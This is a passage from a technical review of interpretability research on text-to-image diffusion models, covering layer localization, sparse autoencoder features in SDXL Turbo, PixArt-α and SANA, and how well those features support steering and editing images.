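LocoGen lets later layers respond to the change in the selected layers, so it measures more than the selected layers' direct effect in Pearl's sense. Suppose layer A adds 1 to the output, and layer B responds to A by adding 2, for a total of 3. If a neutral prompt reduces A's contribution to 0, B's also falls to 0, and LocoGen measures a drop of 3. If we kept B's contribution at 2, the output would drop by only 1, which is A's direct effect. The effect LocoGen measures also includes later denoising steps, because a change in one step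 alters the noisy image that every layer receives in the next.

The swap is still direct in one sense, because it isolates the prompt's effect through a few chosen cross-attention layers while all the others keep the original text. Pearl also defines effects that travel along a restricted set of paths, and this describes LocoGen better. To separate the paths that follow the chosen layers, researchers could use path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe. It lets a changed component affect only one chosen later component, whereas ordinary patching affects everything downstream.

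### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, use the prompt swap only as a final check. They first rank a model's blocks by how much the concept's tokens add to the image tokens, which they call attention contribution. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2$$

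Here $\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the token's value vector, and $W^{h}_{o}$ is that head's part of the layer's final matrix. Averaging the result over image tokens, prompts and random seeds gives one score per block.

Unlike an attention map, this score reflects the length of the value vectors, and it also allows for heads that cancel each other out.

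The measure doesn't compare the contribution with the size of the vector it is added to. An addition of length 2 counts the same in the ranking whether the vector has length 10 or length 100, although it changes the shorter vector much more. The measure also includes only the tokens that name the concept, but in a model with a T5 encoder, later tokens may contain part of the concept too, as the failed edits to DeepFloyd suggest.

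The team tested the ranking on three diffusion transformers, PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). PixArt-α uses cross-attention and FLUX uses joint attention. The concepts were 1,108 artists' styles and 171 other items, including celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. After ranking the blocks on one set of prompts, the team gave the top $K$ blocks neutral versions of new prompts, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". They used CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether the concept still appeared. For styles, they also used CSD, a measure of stylistic similarity.

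The location depended on both the model and the concept. The top-ranked blocks were concentrated in a small part of SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, changing just two blocks noticeably reduced the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while animals were harder to remove. This is probably because an animal such as a black panther shares many features with other animals, so a model can draw much of one without the name.

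The number of blocks that had to be changed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, changing the top four blocks removed about 80 percent of the styles, but Picasso's took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed ones. The evidence for this is thin, because they gave GPT-4o the artists already grouped by number of blocks and asked whether the groups matched known features of their styles.

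Changing more blocks will tend to weaken a concept in whatever order one chooses them, so the best test of the ranking is a comparison with other sets of the same size. The team compared its top six blocks in PixArt-α with the best of all 28 windows of six neighboring blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first:

| Blocks changed | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in CSD score |
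|---|---|---|
| Top six by attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best window of six | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

The ranking achieved about 85 percent of the effect and was roughly 28 times faster. But although it could select any of 376,740 sets of six blocks, one of the 28 windows had a larger effect. Attention contribution is therefore a useful shortcut, but it doesn't reliably identify the blocks that matter most.

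Zarei and colleagues made PixArt-α unlearn artists' styles by fine-tuning only the five top-ranked blocks of its 28. This removed the styles about as well as training the whole model, did less damage to related styles, and used about 30 percent less memory. As with other edits, we would need to know how well fine-tuning five other blocks works before treating this as evidence of where the styles are.

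The results for FLUX are harder to interpret than those for PixArt-α and SANA, where a swap changes the text only in the selected blocks. In FLUX, each block passes its text vectors on to the next. Zarei and colleagues replace the text that enters a selected block, so later blocks also receive text from the neutral prompt unless the original vectors are restored. In that case, swapping the prompt in two blocks might remove a character because those blocks come early enough to affect many others. Staniszewski and colleagues largely avoid this problem by replacing only the keys and values inside a layer.

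The same problem may explain a surprising result in *TexTailor*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image one block at a time with 633 prompts, and found that setting a block's text vectors to zero usually did more harm than removing the whole block. They conclude that the models depend more on the text than on any single block. But when a block is removed, the text can pass unchanged to the next one, whereas zeroed vectors may deprive all the later blocks of the prompt. This would also fit their finding that zeroing the text did the most damage in the early blocks.

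## Sparse autoencoders on the cross-attention blocks of SDXL Turbo

A prompt swap can show that the word "dress" affects the image through a few layers, but not which part of their output represents the dress, because the swap changes the text input for the whole output at once. NeMo worked at the much finer level of single neurons, but a neuron usually helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions in the output that each match one concept better than any single neuron does.

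### Why one neuron mixes several concepts

If a layer used a separate neuron for each concept, it could represent only as many concepts as it has neurons. It can represent more if each concept is a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. Take an invented layer with two neurons and three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
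| dress | 1 | 0 |
| beach | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| fur | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it. The directions are still easy to tell apart. When only a dress is present, the dot product of the layer's output with the dress direction is 1, and its dot product with each of the other two directions is −0.5. When a dress and a beach are both present, the output is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is only about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

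This arrangement is called superposition, and it becomes much more useful in larger layers. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) cite a result that $d$ dimensions can hold at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ vectors of length 1 such that the dot product of any two is at most $\epsilon$. The vectors they study have 1,280 entries, so if we allow dot products of up to 0.3, there is room for at least 1.8 million directions.

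### How a sparse autoencoder works

Given an activation vector $h$, an SAE's encoder computes how much of each learned direction to use:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big)$$

The matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ produces one number per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

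$$h' = W^{\text{dec}}s + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_\rho s_\rho\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Each column $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $s_\rho$ is that feature's strength. Surkov and colleagues keep every direction at length 1, so the strength is also the length of the vector the feature adds. SAE heatmaps therefore avoid one weakness of attention maps, in which a token can have a large weight but contribute little because its value vector is very short. Features can still partly cancel each other because their directions are not at right angles.

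Training adjusts both matrices so that $h'$ comes close to $h$. The loss for one vector is

$$L = \lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h - h'_{\text{aux}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second deals with dead features, which have stayed at zero for the last 10 million training vectors. It uses a second reconstruction, $h'_{\text{aux}}$, made from up to 256 dead features, so that training can make them useful again. With $\alpha = 1/32$, no features were dead at the end of training. Earlier SAEs kept most strengths near zero with a penalty in the loss, whose weight researchers had to tune, while TopK sets the number of active features directly.

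This loss has no term for prompts, objects or human concepts. If a feature fires on dresses, that is a finding about the network's activations, and researchers have to check what each feature responds to.

### Training on four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo can make a picture in a single denoising step, so each picture has only one set of activations to explain. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that contain cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn, compared the resulting pictures for five prompts, and chose the four blocks with the largest effect: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. The prefixes show whether a block is in the down, mid or up part of the network.

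They trained a separate SAE on each block's update, which is the difference between what leaves the block and what enters it:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij} - D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ mark a position on a 16×16 grid, so each vector covers 32×32 pixels of a 512×512-pixel image. The 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million training vectors per block.

Each of the four cross-attention blocks is a stack of ten layers, each with self-attention, cross-attention and an MLP, and the block's update combines the effects of all of them. A dress feature in down.2.1 may come from the word "dress" through cross-attention, from dress-like content that self-attention brought from neighboring positions, or from something an MLP computed from both. An SAE on the block's update can't separate these sources. Finding the feature doesn't show that the concept is located in cross-attention,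 even though the researchers chose these blocks for their role in bringing in the text.

The table shows how well some of the SAEs reconstruct the updates. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the updates that the reconstruction captures. LPIPS measures how much the picture changes when the reconstruction replaces the real update.

| Block | Explained variance, 640 features, k = 10 | 5,120 features, k = 10 | 5,120 features, k = 20 | LPIPS, 5,120 features, k = 20 |
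|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 62.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.219 |
| mid.0 | 51.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.133 |
| up.0.0 | 52.5% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 58.7% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.110 |

The SAE for down.2.1 has the highest explained variance but changes the picture most. This block affects the whole composition, so even a small reconstruction error there can move or reshape objects. Explained variance alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of the picture an SAE preserves.

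More active features always improved the reconstruction, and Surkov and colleagues used 5,120 features with $k = 160$ for their main experiments. The larger $k$ makes the result harder to interpret, because describing one position can take 160 features instead of 10. Most of the features they show and name come from an earlier set with $k = 10$, so the evidence that features are easy to interpret and the main benchmark results come largely from different SAEs.

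### What the features respond to

GPT-4o labeled the features in down.2.1 from images in which each feature was inactive, weakly active or strongly active. Feature 7 fires on dresses, feature 9 on glasses and sunglasses, and feature 5114 on sneakers. Other labels are vaguer, such as containment or organized enclosure for feature 5110. In the other three blocks, the features' effects were too subtle for GPT-4o to produce satisfactory labels.

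To test whether a feature's pictures have something in common, Surkov and colleagues sampled ten pictures from the top 5 percent for each feature and compared them in pairs with CLIP. In down.2.1, the average similarity was 0.76 for SAE features and 0.65 for neurons. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. In the other blocks, SAE features scored between 0.70 and 0.74 and neurons about 0.67. The SAE features are more specific than neurons, but the gap is small for mid.0.

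A feature can be specific and still miss many examples of its concept. For each feature's label, the team generated pictures from the 100 prompts most similar to it. On average, the feature fired somewhere in 60 percent of these pictures, compared with 6 percent of pictures from unrelated prompts. Some misses may be due to bad labels or pictures that didn't follow the prompt. Even so, an inactive dress feature is weak evidence that a picture contains no dress.

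The team also tested whether a feature can produce its concept. They gave the model an empty prompt and activated one feature in down.2.1 with all the others in that block turned off. The resulting pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's label, compared with 0.21 for pictures that naturally activated the feature and 0.12 for random ones. GPT-4o had not seen the empty-prompt pictures when it wrote the labels, so this is good evidence that many features in this block are enough to produce something close to their labeled concept.

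### Adding a feature to a picture

To steer with a feature, Surkov and colleagues add its direction to the update:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

The map $A$ sets how strongly to add the feature at each position, and negative values remove it. Adding a tiger-texture feature with $A$ positive on a pirate's face and zero elsewhere could put stripes on the face. This method leaves the rest of the update unchanged. Changing the feature's strength inside the SAE and using the decoded vector instead would also have changed the picture through reconstruction errors.

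In full SDXL, which uses classifier-free guidance, the stripes depended on which pass received the feature. Adding it to both passes gave no visible tiger texture, even at twice the strength that worked in the pass with the prompt alone. Adding it to the pass with the prompt and subtracting it from the pass without the prompt worked best. This fits the guidance formula, which amplifies a shift in the pass with the prompt but not a shift that both passes share. Opposite shifts of $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ move the combined prediction furthest, by $(1+2w)\Delta$, or $14\Delta$ at $w = 6.5$. Guidance, as well as the feature, therefore contributes a good deal to a striking edit in SDXL.

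### Turning a bunny into a pig

Pictures chosen by hand can make any steering method look good, so the team built a benchmark called RIEBench. It contains pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The test tries to move the pig's appearance into the bunny picture while the model is generating it:

1. Generate both pictures from the same starting noise and save the SAE features in all four blocks.
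2. Use the segmentation system Grounded SAM2 to mark the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
3. Rank the features by how much more they contribute inside the pig than inside the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny picture again, adding the most pig-like features where the pig was and subtracting the most bunny-like ones where the bunny was.

The ranking score for feature $\rho$ is

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{src}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{src}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{tgt}}}$$

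where $s_\rho^{\text{src}}$ is the feature's average strength inside the pig and $s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}$ its average strength inside the bunny. If a snout feature makes up 3 percent of all activation in the pig and 0.5 percent in the bunny, its score is 0.025. A feature for fur that is equally strong in both animals scores zero, so the procedure leaves it alone.

Surkov and colleagues took up to 50 prompt pairs from each of nine categories in PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark, and discarded those where the pictures or masks were wrong. That left 296 pairs, with between 20 (changing a pose) and 47 (changing the style) in each category.

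They compared SAE features with two alternatives. One moved individual MLP neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other was plain steering, which added the pig's entire update and subtracted the bunny's, without an SAE. They varied the strength of each edit, as well as the number of features or neurons moved, and plotted the CLIP score with the pig prompt against the LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture. A good edit raises the CLIP score without raising the LPIPS distance much.

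SAE features gave a better CLIP score for the same amount of change in every category except deleting objects. In the paper's example, a laptop that should have been removed from a lion's table often reappeared elsewhere in the image, probably because the edit removes features only where the laptop was and the prompt still includes a laptop.

Plain steering was also highly effective, which shows that much of what distinguishes a pig from a bunny is already in the updates at those positions, even without breaking them into features. Moving more features at normal strength brings the result closer to plain steering, because together the features add up to the whole update except for the reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is that it lets researchers move part of the difference and leave the rest.

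LPIPS is an imperfect measure of unwanted change here because it doesn't distinguish intended changes, such as the new snout when a bunny is turned into a pig, from damage to the background. Comparing only the parts of the pictures outside the animal would show more clearly which method is more precise.

### The roles of the four blocks

For each edit category, Surkov and colleagues counted how often the ranking selected features from each block. The table shows these counts, what happened when they switched off a whole block, and how far a feature's effect spreads. The last column gives the average change in pixel color, on a scale from 0 to 765, when they strongly suppressed a feature in pictures where it was active.

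| Block | Effect of switching off the block | Edits for which it supplied the most features | Change inside / outside the feature's active area |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | changes the whole composition | none | 148 / 116 |
| mid.0 | subtle and hard to describe | none | 69 / 32 |
| up.0.0 | removes local details | changing, adding or deleting objects; content; pose | 105 / 38 |
| up.0.1 | removes most colors and textures | color, material, background, style | 125 / 27 |

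(The paper's own table labels the inside and outside values the other way round, but its text says that features in the up blocks act mostly inside their active areas.)

The prompt "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a ..." illustrates the division between blocks. In down.2.1, single features matched phrases such as "professor sloth" and "wearing a tuxedo", and turning off another removed the party tents. Features in up.0.0 fired on the suit's buttons and collar, while those in up.0.1 controlled light, shadow and the texture of the animal's hair. The areas that activated up.0.1 features also varied less in color than those for the other blocks, which supports the block's role in color.

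Surprisingly, the benchmark rarely selected features from down.2.1, even though they had strong effects when the researchers added them by hand. The researchers suggest that the paired prompts favor up.0.0, because the details it adds need a suitable context, which the pairs provide. The ranking may also underrate down.2.1, the composition block. The two prompts in a pair share most of their words and the same starting noise, so many of the features that set the composition should be equally active in both pictures and score near zero.

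These counts measure a block's importance only indirectly. The ranking selects the features whose activity differs most between the two pictures, rather than those with the largest effect on the result, and the test edits all four blocks together. The low counts are therefore not enough to conclude that down.2.1 or mid.0 has little causal effect on these edits. Moving features in one block at a time would show how much each block contributes.

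### Whether LocoGen found the same blocks

LocoGen's prompt swaps in SDXL located objects in five cross-attention layers starting at layer 15 and style in three starting at layer 45. To compare these with the SAE results, we have to convert layer numbers into blocks. Six of the 11 blocks contain ten cross-attention layers each and the other five contain two each, for a total of 70. But there are two plausible ways to number them. One follows the order in which the layers run, from down to mid to up. The other puts the mid block last, as the widely used Diffusers library does when it lists the parts of a U-Net. Counting from 0, the blocks contain these layers:

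| Block | Numbered down, mid, up | Numbered down, up, mid |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 14–23 | 14–23 |
| mid.0 | 24–33 | 60–69 |
| up.0.0 | 34–43 | 24–33 |
| up.0.1 | 44–53 | 34–43 |
| up.0.2 | 54–63 | 44–53 |

The object layers fall in down.2.1 either way. This supports the hand tests over the RIEBench counts, although the two methods may be detecting different stages of the same process. An object's name could enter mostly through down.2.1, while the features that best distinguish the finished pig from the bunny appear in up.0.0.

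Whether LocoGen's result for style matches the SAE result depends on how LocoGen numbers the layers. If the numbering follows running order, its style layers are in up.0.1, where the SAE features for style are most common. If the mid block comes last, they are in up.0.2, for which Surkov and colleagues didn't train an SAE.

There may be a similar match in FLUX. Surkov and colleagues trained another SAE on layer 18 of FLUX-schnell, the fast version of FLUX, because switching layers off, patching and steering had all suggested that this layer was influential. If they count from 0, it is the nineteenth block, the same position as the block whose attention maps fit object outlines best in FLUX.1-dev. But they steered with a feature by adding it to the outputs of layer 18 and every later layer, so the edits don't show that changing layer 18 alone would be enough.

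### From one denoising step to many

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, but they also worked without further training on 4-step SDXL Turbo and on 20-step SDXL, a different model whose intermediate pictures start out much rougher. Explained variance stayed high throughout both processes. After the first few steps, the active features changed little from one step to the next.

That stability partly reflects how slowly the activations change, but a feature's effect still varies with the step. When Surkov and colleagues started an intervention later in a 25-step run, more of the original image remained. Features in up.0.1 also began to have an effect at later steps than those in down.2.1, which fits up.0.1's role in texture and down.2.1's role in composition.

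### Predicting the layout during the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi asked how early in denoising SAE features contain information about the finished picture. They trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first, middle and last denoising steps, in one down block, the mid block and one up block.

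Tinaz and colleagues labeled the features by generating pictures from 40,000 prompts and using automatic tools to outline and name the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the intersection over union between its active area and the object's outline was above 0.5. Most features received several names, such as different kinds of food. They then averaged the Word2Vec embeddings of each feature's names into a single vector. Word2Vec places words with related meanings close together.

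They could then predict where a "church" would appear by comparing the vectors of the most active features at each position with the vector for "church" and marking the positions where the similarity was high enough. On 5,000 new prompts, features from the mid block in the very first step gave an mIoU of about 0.26. At that point the network had not finished its first pass, and even its first estimate of the picture showed no recognizable objects. The predictions improved little after the middle step.

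A score of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. When Tang and colleagues tested DAAM, marking the entire image as the object scored about 0.21, though on different pictures and with hand-drawn outlines. The mid block also has only an 8×8 grid, which limits how closely any prediction can follow an outline. Part of the score could come from typical layouts. Tinaz and colleagues found features that fire in fixed places, such as corners or edges, regardless of what the picture contains, and a feature that always fires at the top could easily be labeled "sky". Comparing each prediction with a picture made from the same prompt but different noise would show how much the score depends on the particular picture.

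Their interventions give stronger evidence that the layout is still open in the first steps. They added features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. They also added features for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting across the whole picture:

| Stage of denoising | Object features in one quarter | Style features everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Early | the object moves there | composition changes, but not the style |
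| Middle | the object stays where it was | style changes, composition stays |
| Final | only small details change | only small textures change |

In one middle-stage picture, the large book stayed in place, but a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a second book. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the model settles composition in the early steps and style in the middle steps. Their evidence is a set of example pictures with three objects and three styles, and they intervened only in the mid block.

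The failure to change style early could also come from how the team matched features across steps. Each stage has its own SAE, so feature 1722 in one is unrelated to feature 1722 in another. The team chose the style features at the middle step and matched them to features at other steps by comparing their Word2Vec vectors, which come from lists of objects. The early SAE may have no good match for a cartoon feature, or the method may have picked the wrong one. The results for objects don't depend on this matching, since the team selected every feature at the relevant step whose list contained the object's name.

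### Sparse autoencoders that include time

Training one SAE for each step makes it hard to follow a feature through the process. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead used a single SAE for all steps in each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, and gave it the step number. Before encoding an activation $x$, TIDE rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

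This accounts for activations having different typical sizes and averages when the picture is mostly noise than when it is nearly finished.

The change made training much faster, but the final reconstructions improved only a little. The table gives averages over all 28 blocks on new data:

| SAE | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
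| Ordinary, trained on a sample of positions | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE, trained on a sample of positions | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture raised cosine similarity more than the timestep information did. The SAEs were not very sparse. They allowed 5 percent of their features to be active at each position, which is nearly 3,700 for the largest SAE, with 73,728 features. A close reconstruction from that many active features is less impressive than one from 160.

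Huang and colleagues found features for classes such as "eagle", for parts such as a beak, and for spatial relations such as near and far. Feature activity changed most abruptly at the step where outlines formed, which agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' description of layout forming early. Huang and colleagues also used the features to age a boy's face and remove Rococo ornament from a building, but they acknowledge that specialized editing methods still give better results.

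TIDE adapts to the step number but still describes each step separately. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on the whole sequence of activations at a position. But most of an activation carries over from earlier steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear prediction from the activation ten steps earlier explained about two thirds of the variance. An SAE trained on the raw sequence would therefore use much of its capacity to describe the same content repeatedly.

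Their method, ReSAE, therefore subtracts what was predictable:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at the $i$-th of six sampled steps, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ come from a linear fit. Suppose a single activation takes the values 10, 9, 8.1 and 12.3, and the fitted rule multiplies the previous value by 0.9. Subtracting the rule's predictions from the last three values leaves 0, 0 and about 5, so the SAE only has to encode the starting value and the final jump. Each SAE feature can then represent a change introduced at one step, and the linear rule describes how that change carries over to later steps.

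To test this, Yeung and colleagues used 290 of the RIEBench pairs. They switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known points during generation, then tried to recover that point from the SAE features. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The table compares ReSAE with the same kind of SAE trained on raw sequences.

| Measure | ReSAE | SAE on raw sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Features that act mainly at one point | 64% | 4% |
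| Variance of the activations explained | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Variance of the unpredicted changes explained | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Switch found by a classifier using all features | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Switch found by a classifier using five features | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Switch read from the timing of the five features that changed most | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The first row favors ReSAE because it measures timing after subtracting the same linear prediction that ReSAE uses in training. With simple differences between steps instead, the figures are 59 and 37 percent. The reading from five features is more convincing because it needs no trained classifier, and it also placed the change at the start in 260 of 290 runs that used the second prompt from the beginning.

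Separate SAEs trained on the same remainders at each step found the switch more often than ReSAE when the classifier could use all features, with an accuracy of 0.63, but they can't follow a feature over time. Five ReSAE features hardly helped to identify the kind of edit, though they were much better for detecting when something changed.

Yeung and colleagues then compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from a class label instead of a prompt. They switched the class at one of three points. ReSAE identified the point in 62 percent of cases with five features and 80 percent with all features, compared with 54 and 51 percent for the TIDE-style SAE. But a classifier given only the overall size of the change in the features was right about 85 percent of the time for ReSAE and 90 percent for the TIDE-style SAE. Earlier switches cause larger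 changes, so on this task the identity of the features adds less than the main comparison suggests.

The same paper repeats the steering test on all 296 RIEBench pairs with Stable Diffusion 1.5. At an LPIPS distance of 0.15, ReSAE raised CLIP similarity by 0.184 and plain steering raised it by 0.139, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. An SAE trained only on the first step and reused at all the others, much as Surkov and colleagues did, raised it by 0.135. These edits moved the full difference between the two pictures' features, whereas Surkov and colleagues moved a selected part of it. An SAE seems to give little advantage for steering when researchers use all its features at once, so choosing the right features matters a lot.

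## Finding the sparse feature that matches a named concept

A sparse autoencoder yields thousands of unnamed features, so someone who wants to turn a dress red must first find the right one. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o label features from example pictures, and for RIEBench they compared the features active in two pictures. Labeling adds a step for every feature, and the comparison requires a picture that already shows the desired result.

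Even a correct label may not predict what happens when researchers steer with a feature, because it only describes what makes the feature fire. A feature could fire on every red dress and still do little to turn a green dress red. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a feature detects a concept and whether steering with it controls that concept.

### Matching words to image patches

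Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, search for features with a text query, without writing a description of any feature. They use SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, as CLIP does. They build an index as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and find the position in each one where the feature is most active.
2. Cut out a small patch around that position, and keep the 64 patches with the strongest activation.
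3. Turn each patch into a SigLIP 2 vector and average the vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations.

The average for feature $i$ is

$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E(P_{ij})\big)\Big)$$

where $E(P_{ij})$ is the SigLIP 2 vector of patch $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, and $\nu$ rescales a vector to length 1. A feature enters the index only if it is active in at least 64 of the 10,000 pictures, so the search can miss features for rare things.

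In direct retrieval, the search picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for "red dress". This can return a feature for dresses of any color. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the vector for "dress", which leaves mostly the color:

$$r = \nu\big(t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\big)$$

If the original prompt already asks for a green dress, the search subtracts "green dress" instead.

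In an invented example, the vectors have only two entries, one for dresses and one for redness. "Dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6).

| What the feature fires on | Average patch vector | Direct match | Contrastive match |
|---|---|---|---|
| dresses, some of them red | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| red things, some of them dresses | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

For "red dress", direct retrieval picks the dress feature, which won't change the color, while contrastive retrieval picks the red feature. In the paper's example with this phrase, subtracting "dress" also eliminated a feature that responded mostly to the object.

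To edit a picture, Xu and colleagues outline the dress with the segmentation model SAM 3 and generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise. At every denoising step, they change the activations inside the outline:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R\,\hat u$$

Here $\hat u$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $R$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that block and step. A strength of $\rho = 0.15$ therefore adds a vector 15 percent as long as a typical activation.

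### Good reconstruction with few usable features

The search works only if the SAE has enough active features. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that make a picture in one step. The SAEs covered five layers, five ways of preparing the input or the SAE's starting bias, and three designs: TopK, L1 (which penalizes the total activation) and JumpReLU (which learns a minimum activation for each feature).

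A TopK SAE at layer 2 of Nitro explained 99.97 percent of the variance, but only 1.5 percent of its features had fired in the most recent 256,000 training tokens. Only one of 184 sampled features was active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures.

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) reports the same problem with FLUX.1 Schnell. Without normalization, more than 99 percent of the SAE features were dead, although the SAEs could still explain over 60 percent of the variance. Most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies in a few dozen directions, so an SAE can explain much of it by reproducing those directions and ignoring the rest, which may include the direction for a dress. When the researchers rescaled the inputs so that every direction had equal variance, the share of dead features fell below 30 percent.

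In the SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro, starting the bias at the average activation, called centering, had a similar benefit. It increased the share of active features in every matched comparison. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, it made the searchable index 1.8 to 4.4 times larger and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. The TopK SAEs used for steering each already had over 10,000 searchable features, and centering didn't consistently help them.

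These figures for centered TopK SAEs on SANA-Sprint show that depth matters too. The last column gives the share of sampled features active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures.

| Layer | Explained variance | Features active in training | Features active in enough pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 35.0% | 18.5% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| 26 | 85.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

Choosing a layer by explained variance would favor layer 2, where the fewest features are usable. But Xu and colleagues steered only at layer 14, so the table doesn't show that layer 26 is best for editing.

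### One feature against a dense direction

The steering benchmark contains 100 target concepts, such as a metal chair, a striped shirt or an open umbrella, each in ten contexts. In half of the contexts, the prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a different one, such as "closed" for the umbrella. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target text and the image region around the object. LPIPS outside the object measures unwanted change.

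Xu and colleagues compared the retrieved feature with a dense direction, which isn't limited to a few features. To compute this direction, they generated one picture from the original prompt and another from a prompt for the desired result, then took the difference between their average activations inside the object. The table compares the dense direction with single features found by contrastive retrieval in the best SAE for each model. Gains and LPIPS are multiplied by 1,000.

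| Model | Gain, dense direction | Gain, one feature | Share of dense gain | LPIPS outside, dense direction | LPIPS outside, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 60 | 54–55 |
| SANA, several steps | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 219 | 242 |

The shares averaged 79, 69 and 82 percent over all 15 SAEs for each model. The multi-step SANA model used the SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint, so the features remained useful when generation took more steps. Color and texture were easier to change than state or shape.

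The reported gains are higher than a user would normally get, because the team tried ten strengths for every case and reported the one with the highest gain, while a user would normally have to choose a strength without knowing the score. The dense direction was also scored at its best strength, so it's hard to tell how much the 86 percent would change at a fixed strength. Even a useless direction could score above zero when the best of ten noisy scores is reported, and the benchmark includes no randomly chosen feature to measure this effect.

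SigLIP 2 also retrieves the feature, selects the strength and scores the result, which favors edits that suit SigLIP 2. Both kinds of retrieval had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Contrastive retrieval had the higher average gain in all 45 comparisons. The improvement was 40 percent on SANA-Sprint and 11 percent on Nitro.

### Detection is not control

For "red dress", raising one feature's strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The outline limits where the vector is added, but later attention layers can carry its effects elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suggest that retrieval doesn't guarantee a contained edit because it selects features by what activates them, while the side effects depend on what the features' decoder directions add to the network.

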